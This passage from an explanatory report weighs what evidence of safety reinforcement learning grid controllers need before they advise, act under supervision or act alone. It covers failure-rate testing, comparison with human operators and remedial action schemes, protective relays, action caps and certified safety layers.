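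Strong evidence shows that constrained RL does not rule out violations. Its theorems mostly bound averages, and constrained controllers still broke limits in the grid benchmarks.

Whether testing is enough depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose a learned controller cuts Great Britain's balancing costs by 5%, saving £150 million a year, but could cause a £5 billion blackout. The expected damage equals the savings if the blackout happens about once every 33 years. To show with 95% confidence that blackouts are rarer than that, an operator would need about 100 years without one. Showing that the expected damage is less than a tenth of the savings would take about 1,000 years without a blackout.

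These requirements are much looser than the nuclear benchmark, but a trial on a live grid would still be far too short to show that a controller meets them. Simulation could provide the necessary years of operation, but only if it represented rare events correctly. Testing is therefore a poor basis for letting a controller act alone where it could cause a national blackout. If a controller's worst mistake would cost a few thousand pounds, an operator could accept a higher failure rate and show in a reasonable time that the controller meets it.

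### Are operators and existing controllers proven safe?

Nobody has proved that human operators always keep a grid safe. Before the Spanish blackout, for example, operators took measures that raised the voltage. If operators accept this risk from people, demanding perfection from a learned controller could exclude a system that would make fewer mistakes.

A reasonable reply is that operators and existing controllers have a long record on real grids, while a new policy has none. Their errors may also follow different patterns, since two operators might respond differently to the same unusual situation, but every copy of a deterministic policy will make the same mistake given the same measurements. A controller that acts every five minutes also makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it has many chances to encounter something unusual.

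Remedial action schemes are a better comparison for a reinforcement learning controller than human operators are, because they already act without waiting for a person. NERC's rules for these schemes do not require a formal proof, which is strong evidence that automatic action on a grid does not always need one.

The comparison has limits because the schemes follow fixed logic. If a scheme depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, engineers can check all 1,024 combinations, which amounts to a proof about its logic. They cannot check every possible input to a neural network that receives hundreds of continuous measurements. A certified layer around the network would restore some of this ability, since engineers could examine the layer instead of the network.

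Requiring proof for every controller would therefore be inconsistent. An operator could instead require a learned controller to be at least as safe as what it replaces. That is still hard to demonstrate for rare blackouts without a proof or a long record.

### Does protection equipment limit the harm?

A grid with a learned controller would still have protective relays, which work whatever the controller does, as long as it cannot change their settings.

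But most protection works by disconnecting something, which can cut off customers or, as in Spain, spread the problem. The objection is therefore stronger for local, brief violations than for those that could start a cascade.

An operator can also limit the controller's actions. If an area has 1,000 MW of reserve and the controller can move total generation by at most 200 MW per step, one wrong action will not exhaust the reserve. Five wrong actions in the same direction could, so the operator would also need to cap the total change from the planned schedule, say at 500 MW.

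The cap alone is not enough if the 1,000 MW of reserve has to cover the loss of the largest power station. If the controller's output were already wrong by 500 MW, that loss would leave a gap of 1,500 MW. The operator would have to hold an extra 500 MW of reserve or keep the controller within a smaller range. This is a simple certifiable guarantee about total power balance, since an engineer can check the arithmetic without analysing the neural network. It does not cover line loading, voltage, or switching, where one action can redirect a large flow.

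### Advice, supervised action and autonomous control

A tool that only gives advice needs less evidence of safety because a person decides whether to follow the advice. ERCOT already retrains forecasting models every day on the previous ten days of data, without having to prove each new version safe. In the evening hours of a typical week, its forecast for large flexible customers was off by 16% on average. An operator can allow for errors of that size, but a safety layer that assumed the same forecast was off by at most 10% would lose its guarantee.

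Advice still carries risk if operators come to accept it without much thought. A tool that makes a proposal every five minutes, one in 1,000 of which is dangerous, will make about 105 dangerous proposals a year. An operator who catches 90% of them will let about ten through. Catching even that many may be difficult, since the operator would have to review 288 proposals a day, almost all of them safe. Human approval is an effective check only if the operator has the time, the information and an independent way to test the proposal.

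In supervised action, a controller carries out its decisions while a person watches and can intervene. This works for slow processes. If a controller starts discharging a battery too early, a supervisor may have an hour to correct it. The Spanish cascade was too fast for a supervisor to diagnose the problem and respond. The AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems, but this is of little use at that speed.

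EPRI has not yet published what evidence it will expect at each level of autonomy. The table lists the evidence that the arguments above would justify expecting.

| Use | What stops a wrong action | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | An operator rejects it | Test results, explanations and records of how often operators catch errors |
| Supervised action | An operator intervenes in time | The same, plus trials showing that operators can respond fast enough |
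| Autonomous control with small possible harm | Fixed caps on what the controller can do | A check that the worst permitted action is tolerable, plus a tested failure rate |
| Autonomous control that could start a cascade | A safety layer or protection equipment | A certifiable guarantee for stated limits and disturbances, plus tests of its assumptions |

A certified layer is a reasonable requirement for autonomous control that could start a cascade, because neither human approval nor a feasible amount of live testing offers enough protection. No operator or regulator discussed here requires one yet. PJM's load-shedding method shows how a certifiable check could also help in an advisory role. Before an operator approved a plan, separate software could calculate whether it would keep every line within limits after each listed failure. The operator would still make the final decision, but would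 no longer have to judge 16 outages and ten contingencies by experience alone.
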